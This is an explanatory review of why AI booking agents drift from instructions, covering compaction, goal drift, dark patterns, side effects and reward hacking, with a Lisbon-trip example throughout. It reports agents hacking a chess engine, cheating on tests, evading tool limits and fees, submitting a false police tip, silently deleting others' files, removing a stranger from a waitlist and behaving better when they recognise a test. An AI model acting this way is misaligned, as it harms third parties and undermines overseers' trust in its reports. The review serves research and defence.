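Estimates of how many rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long transcripts and found that on average only 17% remained afterward. They tested mostly small open models and stitched many of the transcripts together from separate conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the users' 269 requirements survived the next compaction. The 81% figure is probably closer to what users of commercial agents experience, though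 it comes from programming.

Even in those sessions, the summaries omitted only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. A coding agent can also reread its files to see what it has built, but those files may not show that it was told to leave something alone.

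A booking agent's summary can have the same weakness. Suppose the Lisbon agent's summary reads: "Outbound flight chosen for Tuesday evening. Still to do: find the cheapest return after the conference ends on Friday, then book the hotel." The summary is accurate but omits the Sunday deadline. If a Monday flight is $60 cheaper than any weekend flight, the agent will buy it.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse because each summary draws on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, and told them to keep the user's constraints when summarising. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. For models with large context windows, compacting more often made little difference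 to task scores, so the scores gave little sign that rules were missing.

Harness designers can reduce the damage. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original request word for word and adds the summary after it. That would preserve the Sunday deadline, but not a condition the traveller added later, such as "no hotels without a lift". Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any rules into a separate list, which the harness attached to each summary. Over 90% of the rules survived, and the main model followed them in 93–96% of test questions.

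An agent can also start to neglect an instruction that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion of the instruction and cites evidence that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows. Repeating the rule may help, but a harness that only keeps it in the context does not.

### Pressure towards another goal

Agents read a lot of text their users didn't write, and some of it favours a different goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such text on an agent in a simulated investment fund. The agent was instructed, for example, to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news and emails that favoured profit, such as complaints from investors about poor returns, though none ordered it to change its goal.

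The researchers ran the agent with and without this pressure and measured the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal. The drift score was the drop in that share under pressure, from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

The test covered four models from 2024. Given a simple statement of the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to minimise emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to maximise profit. Drift fell significantly when the agent was told that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other.

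In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Agents were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held. A booking agent might similarly switch to a better hotel but forget to release the room it held at the first one.

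To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the instruction could not explain the effect. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, much as in the adding task. The evidence is weak, however, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant and an agent that merely copied the random text would have counted as drifting.

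*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of them kept to their goal for 30 rounds under pressure. The researchers then had newer models continue from the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Some reasoning models recognised the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests.

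Such handovers could matter for bookings if a company uses a cheap model to search and a better one to pay. If the cheap model has spent 30 steps ranking hotels by guest rating and ignoring the price, the better model might do the same, even with the $1,500 limit still in its context.

The effect depends on the task. Menon and colleagues also tested agents that had to order patients in an emergency department by insurance status, under pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well from an inherited history in this task. In the trading simulation, GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal once the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Some apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

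*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) examines instructions that conflict with values a model acquired in training. Three coding agents each worked through 12 requests under a standing rule while comments in the code argued against it, with ten runs per condition. One rule put speed above security by telling the agent to skip a repeated identity check. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. When the rule favored security and the comments argued for speed, it showed little drift.

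Many programmers would think the check was worth keeping, but GPT-5 mini still departed from its instructions by keeping it. Models can also drift towards less caution. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a user privacy rule when comments said that anonymising the data made it less useful.

The trading and coding experiments show that an agent can abandon an instruction that is still in its context, and the runs without pressure suggest that the pressure was the cause. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in bookings. The researchers made the two goals incompatible and kept up the pressure throughout, whereas a traveller's conditions are usually compatible. The agents also worked with stocks and code, not with shops designed to influence buyers.

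Still, travel sites do apply pressure, with messages such as "Only two rooms left at this price". Some of this pressure might also trigger a model's tendency to be cautious. If the Lisbon traveller has said not to buy insurance, the agent may still read warnings about foreign hospital bills on several checkout pages. The coding results suggest that such warnings could change the agent's behaviour, but none of these three studies tested that.

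### Web pages built to sell extras

Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate people into choices they didn't intend. Examples include a pre-ticked insurance box, a "No thanks" link in pale grey and a countdown that restarts when the page reloads. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes a flower shop that preselects its most expensive bouquet and premium shipping.

*DECEPTICON* found that dark patterns steered agents more often than they steered people. Some of the most effective designs made the unwanted option difficult to refuse or implied that many other customers had chosen it. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents with three language models. When a page contained a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. This figure doesn't measure how often real purchases go wrong, because many pages have no dark patterns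 and some have several. The rate for a whole checkout also can't be calculated from the 41% alone, because adding more patterns changed how susceptible the agents were.

Privacy is at stake as well as money. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to share its user's information for personalised advertising without asking first.

A budget limit gives little protection against extras. The Tuesday trip to Lisbon costs $1,380, so a pre-ticked $95 insurance policy would bring it to $1,475, still under the limit. An agent that buys the policy has failed to infer that someone who asks for a flight and a hotel wants to pay only for those. It hasn't forgotten an instruction, because the traveller never mentioned insurance. A harness could prevent the purchase by comparing the final price with the sum of the selected fare and room rate, and stopping the payment if they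 differ.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *DECEPTICON* warns that improved reasoning, planning and adaptability may make agents easier to manipulate. This may be because an agent that uses more of the information on a page also gives more weight to the sales pitch.

Pages can also contain hidden instructions for the agent to do something harmful, such as sending the user's passport number to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection.

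### When the user changes their mind

Sometimes the agent keeps to its instructions but the user's wishes change. Halfway through the search, the Lisbon traveller might write, "They've moved my talk to Friday." A Wednesday evening flight would then be early enough, and the hotel booking could be a night shorter. The agent has to work out which earlier choices depended on the old date and which conditions, such as the Sunday deadline, still apply.

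*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, a Microsoft study by Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), tested whether models can keep up when a user's request changes during a conversation. The researchers took problems with known answers and worked backwards to construct conversations that ended in the original problem, so the known answer could still be used to grade the model's response. Along the way, the user added details, revised earlier ones or switched to a related task. In one example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan, changes the location to Brooklyn or asks the agent to book a table.

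With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web search and from 86% to 80% on programming.

Switching tasks lowered scores the most in mathematics and database queries. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% in mathematics after two switches alone, compared with 97.0% after two revisions. On web search, however, GPT-5.5 did worst when the user revealed details gradually. The kind of change that lowers scores the most therefore seems to depend on the task, although the search test had only 100 questions.

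Part of the difficulty was working out what the user currently wanted. After each turn, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to describe the user's current request. Its description was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Models also had difficulty acting on the request. In the database task with two switches, GPT-5.5 scored 65%. When the researchers restated the complete current request at every turn, its score rose to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when the whole request came in one message.

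The users in these conversations followed a script, so they never corrected a wrong answer by saying "No, I meant Brooklyn", as a real person might. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier work, in which performance fell by about 30% when users gave their instructions in pieces. It attributes the failures mainly to a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it, not to a lack of ability, and recovers much of the lost performance by rewriting the users' messages. This result is more encouraging for a chat in which the user reads every reply than for an agent that books in the background, because the user then has little chance to correct a wrong assumption before the agent pays.

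### One problem or several?

People often call all of these failures drift, but if drift means a growing departure from the original instructions, the word best describes an agent that gradually gives in to pressure or copies its own bad habits. It fits less well when compaction removes a condition in a single step, or when an agent leaves a pre-ticked box selected on the first page it opens. The same is true when the user's wishes change, because the agent may then go wrong by sticking to the original instructions.

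Each cause leaves a different trace in the context at the step where the agent goes wrong.

| Cause | What the context contains at that step | Evidence on newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | The instruction, and often earlier mistakes | Large improvement on simple tasks, especially in reasoning models |
| Compaction | A summary without the instruction | Large differences between models |
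| Competing pressure | The instruction, and text that favours another goal | Strong resistance to direct pressure, but many models continue inherited drift |
| Manipulative pages | Often no instruction about the extra | No clear improvement |
| Changed wishes | Both the old and the new instruction | Mixed |

The distinction matters because fixing one cause can make another worse. Keeping the original request in the context protects it from compaction. But if the traveller later moves the return from Sunday to Saturday and the summary omits the change, the agent is left with the old Sunday deadline.

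Accumulated errors have probably shrunk the most. Early non-reasoning models lost count within a few turns, while GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Models have improved less evenly at keeping up with a user's changing wishes. After six changes, GPT-5.5 scored 57% on web search, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1, but it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on mathematics.

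Compaction may become rarer in short tasks as context windows grow. Several of the models that Salle and colleagues tested can process about a million tokens, which is probably enough for many single bookings. But an agent that runs for months and reads its user's email can still fill a window that size, and an instruction that stayed in context during every short trial may then be lost, as Yue's was.

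## Why does an agent cause side effects nobody asked for?

An agent can pursue its goal throughout a task and still do harm. When Bird's agent removed a stranger from the gym's waitlist, it was still working on getting a better place in the queue, which its user had raised. Keeping the agent to its instructions would not have protected the stranger, because the instructions didn't mention other members.

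Suppose a plan earns one point if the user gets into the class and nothing otherwise. If the user is fourth on the waitlist, waiting might succeed one time in ten, for an average score of 0.1. Removing the three people ahead might succeed nine times in ten, for an average of 0.9. The score doesn't count the harm to those three people, so even if waiting were just as likely to work, the two plans would score the same.

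The usual example in AI research comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and the quickest path knocks over a vase. If the objective covers only the box, the robot has no reason to go around. The designer could add the vase to the objective, but the room also contains a lamp and a sleeping cat. Nobody, including the designer and the Lisbon traveller, can list everything an agent should leave alone.

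Unlike that robot, a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people wait their turn, and in Aikido's ten runs the agent cancelled another member's booking only twice. The point score describes a pressure on the agent's choices, but other things the agent has learned may outweigh it.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is when a system meets the letter of its objective but not the purpose. The objective may be a written instruction, a score or an automatic test. When it is a score or a test, researchers often call the behaviour reward hacking. Efroni (2026) describes reward hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

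*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games by normal play, but it hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of runs.

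Editing the board defeats the purpose of playing chess, but an agent that removes somebody from a gym class does get its user a place. A stricter check that the booking exists would therefore catch an agent that mistakes a "thank you" page for a ticket, but not one that removes another person. Catching the removal requires an objective that covers something besides the booking.

### How training can favour workarounds

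Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the grader gives one point for a completed booking and none for anything else, and some bookings are impossible within the rules. The model can then earn a point on those bookings only by finding a way around the rules, since it gets nothing for stopping and reporting the problem.

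Punishing workarounds helps only if the grader notices them. Say it catches a workaround with probability d and then gives a score of −c. If undetected workarounds always succeed, they score on average:

(1 − d) − d × c

Stopping is better only if this is less than zero, so c must be greater than (1 − d) / d. A grader that catches one workaround in ten would have to deduct more than nine points each time. If it also gave half a point for an honest report that the booking was impossible, a deduction of more than four points would be enough. But it would then have to check that the booking really was impossible, or the model could learn to give up early.

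Telling an agent what counts as finished may have a similar effect, even without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could copy any teammate's work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments did not involve bookings, but a personal agent that keeps notes on how it got past one website could plausibly repeat the trick on the next.

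The agent loop can also produce workarounds. An agent that keeps varying its request until a reservation site accepts it may end up booking something the user didn't ask for.

### The user or the grader?

A model trained on scores might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent had learned to run to the right, which looked the same as going for the coin until somebody moved the coin.

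To separate the two motives, the researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents to teach it that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

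This evidence supports the idea that training can pull an agent away from what its user wants, but it doesn't show how often this happens in bookings. Companies also add safety training before they release a model, and o3 is no longer a recent model. A model trained with a grader that rewards completed checkouts might complete a booking when the traveller would have preferred to hear that nothing suitable was available.

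### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on live websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web-fetching tool.

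The example closest to booking is an agent submitting a web form. In a July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, so the prohibitions did not cover the tip. The police site marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

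Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step. If the traveller had asked an agent only to fill in the passenger details for the Lisbon flight and it did the same, it would have bought the ticket.

Another case resembles the agent that uses a former employer's discount code. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic groups most of these actions under "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Rewarding task completion would encourage such workarounds, though the pattern alone can't show that training caused them. The false tip fits less well because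 nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content.

A month earlier, Anthropic had investigated more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests and identified "recklessness", meaning "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that describes a live cancellation as a test may be making a similar mistake.

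The October report shows that such incidents happen on ordinary websites, but a traveller can't tell from it how likely they are. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but its instructions in the police case prohibited purchases and logins, and a consumer's booking agent often needs both.

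### How much the choice of model matters

The December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports how often 20 models cheated while carrying out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating occurred in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% with Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wide enough to include harm to other people. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists what it covers: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

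The rates don't carry over directly to bookings, because a test for cheating has to include chances to cheat, and many hotel reservations have few. The nearly eightyfold difference between models on the same scenarios is more useful. It suggests that side effects of this kind are avoidable, and that a company's choice of model could affect strangers more than anything the user types.

Low scores deserve some caution because models may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison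 used a single artificial task. Scores may also be too low because monitors miss cases, so UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

Users complain about agents doing more than they were asked far more often than about reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and labels 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking. An AI classifier assigned the labels, and the reports come from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. Users also find it easier to notice when an agent does too much than when it fools a check.

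### Putting a price on impact

Since nobody can list everything an agent should avoid damaging, some researchers have tried to penalise impact in general. The agent still earns its reward for the task but loses points for changes that close off future possibilities.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure this by asking which situations the agent could still bring about. They call each possible situation a state. The reachability of state y from state x is:

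R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y when it follows π. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so more distant states have lower reachability. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, reachability becomes the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

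The penalty at time t compares the actual state, s_t, with a baseline state, b_t:

D = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(0, R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s))

The sum is over every state s in S, the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. Only states that have become harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline add to the penalty, D. The agent maximises its task reward minus β × D, where β sets how much side effects matter.

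Taken strictly, this would treat a refund with a one-dollar fee as a failure to restore the old situation, since the balance never returns to exactly what it was. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also define a softer version:

R(x; y) = max over π of Σ (1 − γ) × γ^t × E[e^(−δ(x_t, y))]

The sum runs over all future steps t, x_t is the agent's state t steps after x, and δ measures how different x_t is from y. A state that differs from y by a dollar now counts almost as much as y itself.

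### Compared with what?

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Each of the obvious choices can reward strange behaviour.

| Baseline | What it represents | What could go wrong in a booking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the user made the request | Other travellers are filling the flights, so the agent holds seats it doesn't need to keep them available |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent collects its reward for reserving a hotel, then cancels to bring back the earlier situation |
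| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent skipped only its current action | A duplicate ticket becomes part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by cancelling it |

Krakovna and colleagues favour stepwise inaction, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. This removes the incentive to interfere with other people or to undo the task. The comparison also has to include later effects, because an action such as signing up for a free trial changes little today but costs money next month.

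Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue, and the penalty for action a in state s is:

P(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, so the baseline is stepwise. The agent's new reward is:

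R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the total value of doing nothing keeps the penalty on a similar scale across situations. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalises an agent for gaining abilities, which discourages it from acquiring power it doesn't need. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents more careful in small grid worlds. Later work extended the method to SafeLife, a larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life.

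### The waitlist test

Both formulas measure what the agent can still do, and the person who lost a place at the gym was somebody else.

Relative reachability would penalize the removal only if its states included the waitlist, not just the user's own account. The agent could not put the member back, so every state with that person in first place became unreachable. But the size of the penalty depends on the booking software. If the gym had let the agent restore the member in one step, the reachability of the old waitlist would have fallen only from 1 to 0.99. The penalty would then have been almost zero, even if the agent never restored the place and the member missed the class.

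Attainable utility preservation can do worse, because it can penalize an action the user requested more than a side effect nobody requested. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to reserve a restaurant table, clear the inbox and get into this class, and that doing nothing leaves them with values of 8, 10 and 2. Removing the stranger raises the last value to 3. The penalty is 1 / 20, or 0.05 before multiplying by λ, and comes entirely from the user's gain. Now suppose the user asks the agent to buy a plane ticket, which leaves less money for restaurants and lowers the first value from 8 to 5. That penalty is 3 / 20, or 0.15, three times the penalty for removing the stranger.

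A designer could add "this member keeps their place" to the auxiliary goals, but that brings back the list of vases.

### Counting other people's options

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues respond to this problem in *Be Considerate* (2022). They add the interests of others to the agent's own reward. In simplified form, the agent maximises:

α₁ × (reward for the task) + α₂ × Σ V_j(s_end)

V_j(s_end) is how well person j can expect to do from the state the agent leaves the world in, and the sum covers everyone else affected. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how selfish or considerate the agent is. The agent doesn't know exactly what other people want, so it averages over what they might want. Another version is based on which courses of action remain open to other people.

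In the gym case, the agent's choice depends on how it adds up these interests. Suppose the first three people on the waitlist have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of getting into the class, and the user, in fourth place, has none. If the agent removes the first person, everyone else moves up a place, and the user's chance rises to 10%. The removed person loses 60 percentage points, but the next two people gain 50 between them. If the agent adds up the strangers' gains and losses, they lose only 10 points overall, which is exactly what the user gains, so an agent that gives everyone equal weight would be indifferent. If it counts the strangers' losses but ignores their gains, the harm is 60 points, and it leaves the list alone.

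Counting only losses creates a new difficulty, because every booking of a scarce place reduces somebody else's chances of getting one. The Lisbon traveller who buys the last seat on the Tuesday flight takes it from whoever would have bought it next. Almost everybody accepts that but would object to cancelling a ticket that another passenger already holds. The difference is who is entitled to the seat, which the agent has to learn from rules and customs because it can't be worked out by adding up people's chances.

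### Asking which side effects are acceptable

Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that the agent ask the user instead of guessing. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), they divide the world into features, such as whether a door is open. The user has told the agent that it may change some features and must not change others. The agent treats the rest as forbidden until the user gives permission. In Anthropic's police case, by contrast, the model was free to do anything the instructions hadn't excluded.

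The agent may ask about a limited number of unknown features, k. It chooses the set of questions Q that minimises its worst possible regret:

regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [V(Q′ ∩ C) − V(Q ∩ C)]

C is the set of unknown features the user would allow the agent to change, and Q′ is any other set of k questions. Q ∩ C contains the features the agent asks about and gets permission to change. V is the value of the best plan that changes only those features and the ones already permitted. The regret is the most value the agent could lose by asking the wrong questions.

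Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip can ask only one question. Moving the traveller's dental appointment would save $150 on the flight, giving the passport number to a comparison site would save $20, and accepting marketing emails from the hotel would save $5. If the agent asks about the appointment, the worst outcome is that the traveller refuses but would have agreed to share the passport number, a regret of $20. If it asks about either of the others, it could miss the $150, so it asks about the appointment. It also doesn't ask about features that no useful plan would change, which spares the traveller many questions.

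In 2020 the same researchers studied cases where the agent has no plan it knows to be safe, such as when every suitable flight clashes with something in the calendar. Their agent tries to find an acceptable plan, or show that none exists, while asking as few questions as possible.

The method protects only what the agent has represented as a feature, so an agent that never considers other members' places will not ask about them. Asking the user is also the wrong solution when someone else would bear the loss. Bird could have allowed his agent to move his own appointments, but he had no right to give away another member's place, so the agent would have needed a rule against doing that regardless of his answer.

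### Language-model agents

These methods were developed in simulated worlds, where researchers can define the states and calculate the effects of each action. There appear to be few published attempts to apply them to language-model agents. Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied a related idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). They trained a model to leave programmers with more influence over what happened next, and the 18 people in their user study preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. But this protects the options of the person using the assistant, not those of other people the agent might harm, such as the stranger on the waitlist.

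Nobody can list every possible state of every airline's website, and a booking agent often can't tell what a click will do until it has clicked. Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either, because fares rise and rooms sell out while the agent waits.

Developers could still use a crude impact penalty in training. They control the whole database of an imitation booking site, so a grader can compare every record before and after a run and deduct points for any change the task didn't require. Tau-bench already fails an agent that alters somebody else's reservation. Training with this penalty would discourage the agent from changing a stranger's booking even when the user's request doesn't mention it. The penalty would not cover harm that doesn't change the database, such as a false tip emailed to the police.

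## Does breaking the task into steps keep the agent on course?

Developers who build a harness can change how the agent works through a task, even if they can't retrain the model. A common change is decomposition, or splitting the task into smaller steps that people or software can plan, check or assign separately.

### Three ways to organise the booking

The simplest design is the bare agent loop, in which the agent chooses one action at a time without a plan. It adapts easily, since the agent can search again if a flight is sold out. But the only reminder that the flight and hotel must share a $1,500 budget is the original request, which gets further back in the context with each step.

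In the second design, the agent writes a full plan before it acts. For Lisbon, the plan might be to look up the opening time, choose a flight that lands before it, choose a return that lands by Sunday evening, find a room that fits the remaining budget, and pay. A mistake in the plan does no harm until the agent acts on it, and the user can read the plan before then. But the agent doesn't know any prices when it writes the plan, so it may have to revise the plan halfway through.

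The third design has a lead agent, often called an orchestrator, which hands the steps to sub-agents, such as one that looks only for flights and another only for hotels. Each sub-agent has a smaller decision to make and less text to read, but it knows only what the orchestrator passes on. If the hotel agent's instructions are "a room in Lisbon, 11 to 14 May, under $1,500", it can't know that the room should be near the venue. One agent's mistake can also mislead the others. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that a fact one agent invents can become shared information that the others act on. If the flight agent reports the wrong landing date, the hotel agent will book the wrong nights.

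Real systems mix these designs. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose orchestrator writes a plan and assigns each step to a sub-agent that can browse, write code or handle files. The orchestrator records whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the plan no longer makes sense, the orchestrator drafts a new one for the user to approve.

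### One budget, two steps

Suppose the flight agent can buy a flexible ticket for $1,000 or a basic one for $850, and the only suitable rooms cost $600 and $530 for the stay. The orchestrator tells both agents that the limit is $1,500. The flight agent buys the flexible ticket and the hotel agent takes the $600 room. Each agent has stayed within the limit it was given, but the trip costs $1,600.

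Checking either step alone would reveal no problem. In general, if each of n steps may cost up to B, the total can reach n × B. Not all of the obvious fixes work.

| What the orchestrator does with the budget | Result |
|---|---|
| Gives each step $1,500 | $1,000 flight and $600 room, $100 over the limit |
| Gives each step $750 | No flight is cheap enough, so the agent gives up on a trip that was possible |
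| Gives the flight step $1,500 and the hotel step whatever is left | The $1,000 flight leaves $500, which won't pay for either room |
| Has both agents search, then compares pairs before anyone pays | The $850 flight fits with either room, for $1,450 or $1,380 |

Of the first three, passing on the remainder could leave the traveller worst off, with a ticket paid for and nowhere to stay, even though it looks the most careful. Comparing pairs works because the budget applies to the whole trip, so the check must too.

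Prices can still change between the search and the payment. Li and colleagues' system, XFlow, lets a developer define one value in terms of others. When one of those other values changes, the software marks the result as out of date and recalculates it, without relying on the model to do so. For example, a developer could define the hotel limit as $1,500 minus the fare. If the basic fare rose from $850 to $910 at checkout, the limit would fall from $650 to $590, and the $600 room would be over the limit.

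### Checking every condition at once

If a trip has two possible fares and two possible rooms, there are four combinations. With 30 outbound flights, 30 return flights and 50 hotels, there are 45,000, and an acceptable one has to meet every condition.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, gave this part of the work to a solver, a program that takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. The language model first turns the request into a list of steps, then turns the steps into code that looks up flights and hotels and states the conditions. For the Lisbon trip, the conditions might include:

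- outbound fare + return fare + room ≤ $1,500
- outbound landing time < conference opening time
- return landing time ≤ Sunday evening, 16 May

The researchers tested the method on TravelPlanner, a set of requests for trips within the United States. GPT-4 alone had produced a plan that met all the conditions for 0.6% of requests, and o1-preview managed 10% even when given all the necessary information. With the solver, the success rate was 93.9% on 1,000 test requests. The scores for the models alone are now out of date, but the solver's advantage is more lasting because it always checks every condition that is in the code.

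The solver also helps when a request is impossible, because it identifies which conditions conflict. The language model then suggests a change, such as a higher budget or a different airline. Hao and colleagues tested this on two small sets of impossible requests, with simulated users who reacted to the suggestions in different ways. On average, the system found a workable trip for 81.6% of one set and 91.7% of the other. A traveller would much rather hear that the budget and the venue conflict than discover later that the agent ignored one of them.

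However, the guarantee covers only the conditions in the code, which a language model wrote. If the model leaves out the Sunday deadline, the solver can produce a trip that ends on Monday, and a user who can't read the conditions won't spot the omission. *VeriPlan* (2025) tries to make formal plan checking usable for ordinary people, because existing tools often require users to understand formal languages.

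### Why a checklist is not enough

A good plan helps only if the agent follows it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with simulated purchasing projects. The user asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one partway through and sometimes mentioned a finished step again. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every required step exactly once and nothing else.

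The researchers varied how the agent learned which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. These are the success rates of Qwen3-235B, an open model, on ten-step projects, with and without reasoning before each reply.

| What the agent had | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
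| The same instruction, plus software that refused wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

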